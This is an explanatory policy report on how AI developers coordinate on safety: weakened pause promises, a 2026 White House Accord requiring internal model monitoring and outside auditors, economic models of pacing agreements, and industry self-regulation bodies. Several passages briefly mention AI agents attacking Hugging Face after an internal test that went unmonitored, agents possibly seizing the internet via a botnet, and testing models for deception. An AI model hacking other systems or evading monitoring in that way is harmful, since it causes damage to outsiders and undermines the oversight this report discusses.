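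Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises, in two situations, to delay a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks, in which case it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. This last promise suits an assurance game, but Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to apply it.

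GovAI was at first rather negative about the change. A company that publishes a worrying risk report and releases the model anyway risks less public scrutiny and regulation than one that breaks a promise to pause. Other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. And if the real obstacle is a collective action problem, Anthropic's own argument implies that it should push harder for regulation.

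GovAI nevertheless came to a more positive view, because it preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept under pressure, and it valued the new risk reports. It also pointed out that the old promise had always been conditional. A footnote in the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people had still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

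Anthropic is still open to pausing. In June 2026 it called on the major developers to consider a coordinated pause that others could verify, Dawn (2026) reported. OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also expressed support for the option of a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that no company has agreed to go first, and that the proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. With these terms undefined, a company could hardly break such a promise, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy named its own thresholds.

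### The Accord

Developers made their latest joint promise at the White House on 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord with President Trump, and OpenAI's president signed for that company. Amazon and Microsoft, both among the first to sign in 2023, are not among the signatories. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

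1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and makes sure that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work as intended.
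4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

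The text set no dates for the four layers, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some milestones with the administration's AI task force, CNA (2026) reported.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

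The wording is weakest for the board review, which the companies only "aim" to hold. The milestones also include no date for a first audit, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor has examined anything.

### Is the Accord better written than the 2023 promises?

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and open to public checking. The Accord does better than the 2023 text in some of these respects and worse in others.

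| | White House commitments (2023) | Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 | 6 |
| Main content | Activities such as testing, reporting and research | Oversight inside each company, plus an outside auditor |
| Protection of model weights | One of the eight promises | Not mentioned in the four layers |
| Information for the public | Reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | None required; reports go to the board committee |
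| Outside check on compliance | None | An auditor or evaluator working with each company |
| Deadlines | None, beyond a promise to start immediately | None at first; some added in December |

The Accord's promises are easier to judge than those made in 2023. Companies then promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what that meant. A company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December. The Accord also suits its signatories better, since nearly all of them are frontier developers, whereas the 2023 list included companies that mostly use other people's models.

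It is less clear what the auditor will measure. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the document neither sets up a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The auditor is to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. In July OpenAI had chosen not to run its monitoring on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who checked only whether the monitoring worked as intended might have found nothing wrong. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could close this gap if the standards define what good controls must achieve.

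The public would also learn less from the Accord than from the 2023 promises if companies did only what each text requires. An auditor could find serious problems and report them only to the board. Hiring outside auditors is still an improvement, because the 2023 text included no outside check on compliance.

### Which promises do companies keep?

Companies most reliably keep promises that also help them sell their products. Every company that signed the White House commitments describes what its models can do, and all but Apple say what people should not use them for. The larger developers have also published safety frameworks, though some were late. Anthropic's filters show that a company will sometimes keep a promise that costs it money, at least while the cost is moderate.

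The record is weaker where outsiders cannot easily see what a company does. Few companies could show that they protect their model weights well, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they share non-public information with the government. Some of the others may be doing more than they disclose. The record is worst for promises to stop, because a developer that keeps one could lose its place in the market. Anthropic dropped its promise before it ever had to act on it.

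Vague promises are a separate problem, because nobody can tell whether a company has kept them. The 2023 signatories promised to advance privacy, and almost any company can point to something it has done for privacy. A government that wants to know whether its agreements work would do better to ask for a few specific actions by a certain date.

### The case for voluntary promises

Voluntary promises are quick to make. The companies signed the Accord less than eleven weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Nearly a month later, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require similar controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Carrying out a promise takes longer, and the Accord's first milestone falls three months after the signing.

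Voluntary promises are easier to change than laws. Companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal and follow one set of practices in countries with different legal systems. If a government had written Anthropic's 2023 thresholds into law, it would have been enforcing limits that the available tests could not measure reliably. But the same freedom allowed four developers to weaken their promises to pause.

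The strongest argument for voluntary promises may be that they can serve as drafts for laws, as safety frameworks did in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers can see which practices companies managed to adopt, and those companies have less reason to oppose a law that requires what they already do. The FRONTIER Act shares many of the Accord's principles, including independent evaluation.

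A pledge can also delay a law by making it look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The Accord states only that it may make sense to turn its measures into law "over time". Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did to keep it and what they would have done anyway. If the Accord's signatories followed that advice, their reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

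## Why must coordination continue after an agreement is made?

A developer that has agreed to slow down would still earn more from a stronger model, and it still cannot see what its rivals are training. So it has to decide again before each large training run whether to keep to the agreement. Economists have modelled how such an agreement can hold for a while and then fail.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

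Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September) calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under what he calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that a company might delay a large training run, hold back a release or limit access to a dangerous capability.

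Two developments persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

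In 2023, he saw little point in slowing down. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument depends on companies using that time for safety work.

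His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic has already promised this.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

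Three rivals replied within two days. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", but that details still had to be worked out. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

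Altman's promise about evaluators was the only specific commitment in these replies. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also asked for legislation, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

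### A model of two firms

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published twelve days after Amodei's first essay, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without government involvement.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate *g*. Both firms are safe while neither exceeds the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Firms that pace together stay at the threshold by moving at speed *g*.

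| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | How strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit | 2 |
| β (beta) | How strongly the rival's capability lowers that profit | 1 |
| *r* | Discount rate: how much less the firm values later profit | 3 |
| *g* | Speed of safety progress | 0.5 |
| λ (lambda) | Hazard: the rate at which disaster arrives above the threshold | Varies |

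A firm with capability *A*, facing a rival with capability *B*, earns profit at the rate *e* to the power (α*A* − β*B*). Both firms earn more if they advance together, because α is larger than β. This example keeps the hazard constant, though it can rise with the distance above the threshold. A hazard of 0.7 means about a 50 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time.

Suppose the two firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β), which is 0.5. Discounting at 3, each firm values this future at

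1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.400

times the profit it now earns in one unit of time. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, which is 1, but each firm may lose everything at rate λ. Racing is therefore worth

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (2 + λ)

What the firms can sustain depends on two cutoffs for the hazard. The lower is (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, and the upper is (1 − *g*)α, which is 1.

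| Hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is below 0.5, a firm gets a higher payoff from racing than from pacing, and it can secure at least the racing value whatever its rival does. An agreement to pace would fail unless somebody outside the two firms changed the payoffs, for example with a fine.

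At a hazard of 0.7, both firms would be better off pacing, yet they can get stuck in a race. A firm that paced alone would get only 0.270, because its rival would pull ahead and create the same danger. If both firms are already pacing, neither wants to speed up, because the other would notice and race too, leaving each with 0.370. As in the assurance game, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An agreement can move the firms from racing to pacing by changing those expectations, but they could still return to racing afterwards.

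When the hazard is above 1, a perpetual race is no longer stable. A firm with a small lead does better by slowing to the threshold's speed for a while, even if its rival never slows, because the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up.

### Hidden progress

So far the model has assumed that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Real developers can study a rival's released models but usually know little about the ones it is still using internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability stays hidden until it is deployed, and only then brings profit and danger. A cheating firm can race unseen for the length of the lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating firm keeps its lead, because both firms have the same top speed.

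At a hazard of 0.7, keeping the agreement is worth 0.400 to a firm, while cheating is worth 0.370 if the rival notices at once and 0.455 if it never notices. Pacing therefore lasts only if the rival detects cheating within about 0.20 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, detection can take up to about 0.61 units, because a firm that cheats is more likely to lose its gains in a disaster. At a hazard of 1 or above, a firm gains nothing by cheating, even if the rival never finds out. But hidden development also makes a race between the two firms possible at every level of hazard.

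These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real developers, and the unit of time does not correspond to any particular number of months. The more useful result is that an agreement is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its progress.

Withholding new capabilities, as Musk suggests, would protect the public from their misuse. The problem is that if research continued at full speed, rivals would learn of them later. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through embedded evaluators.

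An agreement also has to limit something the parties can observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares pacing AI development with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions. Developers may also start improving models in new ways that existing checks miss, so one round of inspections at the start would not be enough.

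### Trust has to be renewed

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that doubt each other's intentions. It assumes that a firm that stops developing cannot restart, and that its rival might be one that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and both outcomes are stable. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

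Improving monitoring to an intermediate speed can make firms less likely to stop. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves the problem, because a firm that stops can then count on a quick response. Developers might reduce the temptation to wait by setting a common date on which all of them slow down.

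Trust depends on what companies have done recently, so an agreement can lose support even if nobody breaks it. Four developers have weakened their promises to pause. Less than three months after Amodei and Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, thezvi judged that the promise "has not entirely survived contact with reality". Rivals have less reason to rely on a company's large promises if it reinterprets its small ones.

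In one version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two firms enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from the agreed speed. The threat works in theory because nobody has to carry it out. Between real companies, a false alarm or a minor breach could trigger it. A lasting agreement probably needs smaller penalties, imposed by someone other than a rival. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

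The firms may also be unable to repair an agreement after it lapses. At a hazard of 0.7, once two firms that are level with each other are more than about 0.035 above the safety threshold, both would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up. Racing firms get that far in 0.07 units of time. The example probably exaggerates how quickly this happens, because its hazard is constant, so being far above the threshold is no more dangerous than being just above it. Still, developers would do better to agree in advance how to handle a breach.

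### A lead changes what a firm wants

An agreement between equals can fail when one of them pulls ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races until it catches up, which adds no danger because that firm is still below the threshold. The leader paces meanwhile, giving up its lead.

In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.7, consider a leader that has reached the threshold. If its lead is 0.05, letting the rival catch up and then pacing together is worth 0.383, compared with 0.370 from racing. If its lead is 0.2, waiting and then pacing together is worth only 0.353, so the leader prefers to race. A breakthrough that widens one company's lead could therefore end an agreement that suited both companies a month earlier.

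The leader would agree more readily if it could keep its lead. If both firms advanced at speed *g* and stayed the same distance apart, pacing would again be worth 0.400 to the leader. But the follower would have to stay behind indefinitely, even though it could safely catch up. Developers that want a lasting agreement will have to decide whether the follower may catch up, and reconsider that decision as their positions change.

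Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but that by staying ahead it also accelerates the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The six-week delay fits that description, though a delay of that length is easier for a company to accept than the loss of its whole lead.

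### Limits and tests go out of date

An agreement's terms can also stop working when the technology changes. Suppose AI tools raise the firms' top speed while safety research advances no faster. At a hazard of 0.7, an increase of just over 20 percent makes racing more profitable than pacing, and the agreement fails even though neither firm has changed its intentions. Recursive self-improvement could have this effect unless it also speeds up safety work or makes the danger clearly greater.

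Growth in computing power creates a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development, one six months behind the other. If the country behind cheated from the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn from the leader as the gap closed. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a secret programme started after one year could catch up in 8.61 months, and one started after two years could do so in 5.74 months.

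Inspectors who may take up to a year to detect cheating are therefore fast enough at the start but too slow later. If a country cheats at month 12 and inspectors take ten months to find out, it will already have overtaken its rival. To keep deterring cheating, the two countries need about twice as much monitoring after two years as at the start. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs the countries more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and a scenario in which computing power doubles every six months. Companies that paused training would face the same difficulty if they kept buying chips.

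Gan suggests tightening the detection standard over time, restarting development earlier, or adding safeguards. Committing both countries to equal, verified safety research would also help by extending the agreement to 25.5 months.

Companies have no agreed measure of capability to base such a schedule on. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause. Tests also lose their value as models improve, as Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge did. An agreement that named those tests in 2023 would have needed new ones by 2026.

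*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme that developers would put into effect "whenever, and each time", a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to keep the tests up to date and decide together what counts as failing, but they would not have to agree on one permanent speed.

### New firms

A company outside the agreement can reach the frontier, and the existing members then have to persuade it to join or decide whether to keep to the agreed pace without it.

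Each additional member also makes the agreement more fragile. Suppose a firm thinks each rival has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. With five rivals, as each signatory of the Accord has, the firm can be only 59 percent confident that the agreement will hold. Monitoring that deters one competitor from cheating may also fail to deter a stronger one. In Gan's model, a country with as many chips as the leader catches up from six months behind in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

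Amodei gives this as a reason for regulation, which would also cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, quotes his argument but objects that such rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers.

### What the two-firm model leaves out

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms that both know the hazard, but real developers can disagree about it. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.7 and the other believes it is 0.4, the second values racing at 0.417 and will not want to pace, however much it trusts the first. Opinions about the actual risk differ far more than that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.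 President Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax", The New Indian Express reported. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore help an agreement as much as evidence about rivals' conduct.

The model also fixes the speed of safety progress, so nobody can raise it by spending more. This leaves out the main purpose of Amodei's plan, which is to use the extra time for safety research. If the firms could raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing would be the only stable outcome at a hazard of 0.7. Developers that spend a slowdown on safety research gain more from it than those that merely wait, and may make the agreement easier to keep.

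Finally, the only harm in the model is a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The model leaves out accidents that mainly hurt outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face, so two firms could keep a pacing agreement and still do too little to prevent such accidents. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted society's losses as well as their own.

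## Can rival companies set and enforce common standards?

A lasting agreement between AI companies needs someone to update its tests, look for breaches and impose penalties mild enough that they will actually be used. The companies could create their own organisation to do this, as nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers did. They already have one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has no power over its members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a stronger one.

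### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, published by the Forum, lists the organization's three tasks: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping companies and governments share information. The Forum also runs a fund for outside safety researchers, which started with just over $10 million from the four founders and several philanthropists, according to its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

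This kind of cooperation works when every member gains from it. A company that discovers a new way to trick models into giving dangerous answers loses little by warning its rivals, and they may warn it next time.

The Forum cannot make a member do anything more burdensome than that. It does not inspect its members, fine them or delay their releases. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all belonged to it when they weakened their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. The Forum can recommend a common standard that covers all three, but it cannot make members follow it.

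### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis proposed a body with more power on 14 July 2026, when he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. (He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. As described by Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the new body would work like this:

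1. It chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public. Other models are exempt.
2. The developer hands over a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it, together with federal agencies and national laboratories, for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
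3. The body updates the tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually writes secret ones so that developers cannot train their models to pass.
4. Sharing models is voluntary at first. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Industry would provide most of the money, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent.

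Developers had a selfish reason to like the proposed standards body, which would at least make the rules predictable. In June the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing and on a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Amodei, however, wanted a government agency to hold that power.

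The proposal focuses on tests before release. These would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. A standards body would also need rules for how companies use and test models internally.

### SAFA

The White House was interested at first. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further, according to a Chinese-language account by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

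The three companies went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of the year or early in 2027. No founding announcement, rulebook or list of members had appeared by early December, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

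李 lists four intended functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out what the companies' existing voluntary commitments require in practice
- accrediting auditors

Common reporting rules could be especially useful. Each developer now decides what counts as an incident, so a company that reports many may simply have a broader definition than its rivals.

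The working group has discussed several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the technical problems well but would have conflicts of interest, because METR might seek accreditation from SAFA and SAFA would set standards for OpenAI.

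The working group has not decided who would have to join SAFA, whether SAFA would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. CAISI already tests models for the government, and some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources for the growing workload.

SAFA may also be too late for the first audits under the Accord. Signatories must hire their auditors by 31 December, so unless SAFA starts work within weeks, each company will choose its first auditor before any common accreditation exists.

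### Cooperation without a standards body

Two rivals can also work together directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published their results on 27 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported.

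Anthropic's praise for o3 is more believable than the same praise from OpenAI would have been. Rivals have the skill to find each other's mistakes and a commercial reason to look for them. But two companies about to publish reports on each other may both be tempted to go easy on each other. The tests also took place after the models were released, so they could not have delayed a release, and either company was free to refuse a second round.

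Anthropic and OpenAI acted together again on 5 December 2026, when they disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and neither would publish its methods. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Each will move its systems to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that does not share these weaknesses, by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

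Keeping the methods secret works only if both companies do it, since attackers could learn them from either. Secrecy requires little sacrifice from each company, while slowing research would have required a greater one. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They may be right, but the episode shows that companies can also cooperate to resist limits on their work.

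### INPO: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants, which is why Joseph Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

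About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants, who know from experience where problems are easily missed. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and at a yearly meeting the chief executives learn how their plants compare. The ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer expects its customers to belong to INPO, and federal rules require plants to carry insurance, so an operator cannot easily leave INPO.

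INPO's influence also depends on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to Rees, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

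Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer after INPO began its work. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Neither organization caught the corrosion that had eaten almost through the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio before workers found it in 2002.

AI companies would find peer inspection harder than nuclear operators did. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they had little to fear from another operator's engineer visiting. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see a direct competitor's trade secrets.

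### Responsible Care: rules without penalties

The chemical industry's programme also followed a disaster, the 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. A few years later the US industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the programme's early years, members reported on their own progress with no compulsory outside check, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

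In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the toxic emissions that about 3,600 facilities belonging to 1,500 firms had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did not improve faster than other firms, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

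Firms chose whether to join, so members might have differed from other firms to begin with. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent.

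These results are consistent if members mostly acted in their own interest. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and damages the reputation of the whole industry, while steady pollution mainly harms the neighbours. An AI body without penalties might likewise help its members avoid embarrassing failures but do little about harm to outsiders. The chemical association seems to have recognised this weakness in its scheme, since it began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

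### FINRA: compulsory membership and fines

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them and watches the markets for manipulation, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees fund it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker generally cannot leave FINRA and keep trading for the public. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

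Government supervision has mattered most when the industry's own body failed. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding those prices let them keep a wider gap between what they paid for shares and what they charged. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, had failed in its duty to police the dealers and that they had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

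Compulsory membership and fines do not guarantee good inspections. In a 2009 review of its own conduct, FINRA found that it and its predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. Staff had hesitated partly because they doubted they had authority over the investments. An AI body could make the same mistake if its rules covered released models but not the ones a company uses internally.

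### What an AI body would need

| | INPO | Responsible Care (1990s) | FINRA | SAFA (as planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why companies join | They need insurance | They want to stay in the trade association | The law requires it | Undecided |
| Who checks | INPO staff and peers from other plants | Each company itself | FINRA's examiners | Accredited auditors, perhaps also SAFA |
| Penalties | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance | None in practice | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
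| Government backing | NRC can close a plant | No regulator enforces the codes | SEC supervises FINRA | None |

Companies have to be worse off if they stay outside. Hassabis hopes that developers will see prestige in having a model tested as frontier-class, but a company that objects to the whole idea, as Meta does, will not join for prestige. Insurers or large customers could insist on SAFA certification, much as the nuclear insurer relies on INPO. The reported plans have not included such an arrangement.

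The body also needs inspectors who do not work for the company they inspect. Accredited auditors are a sensible choice for AI because companies would not have to let a rival's engineers into their offices. But SAFA would have to specify what a good safeguard achieves, which the Accord leaves each company to decide.

SAFA has announced no penalties. Expulsion alone would be a poor one, because a body loses its influence over any developer it expels and so will hesitate to expel a large one. Smaller penalties are more credible. SAFA could publish an adverse finding, order extra inspections or withhold certification from one model. Members could also pay a deposit and lose part of it after a breach.

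SAFA's greatest weakness is that, unlike INPO and FINRA, it has no regulator behind it. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called self-policing "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The government showed in June that it could freeze a model, but it acted through an improvised order. SAFA would be considerably stronger if a serious adverse finding went to an agency with legal power to act on it.

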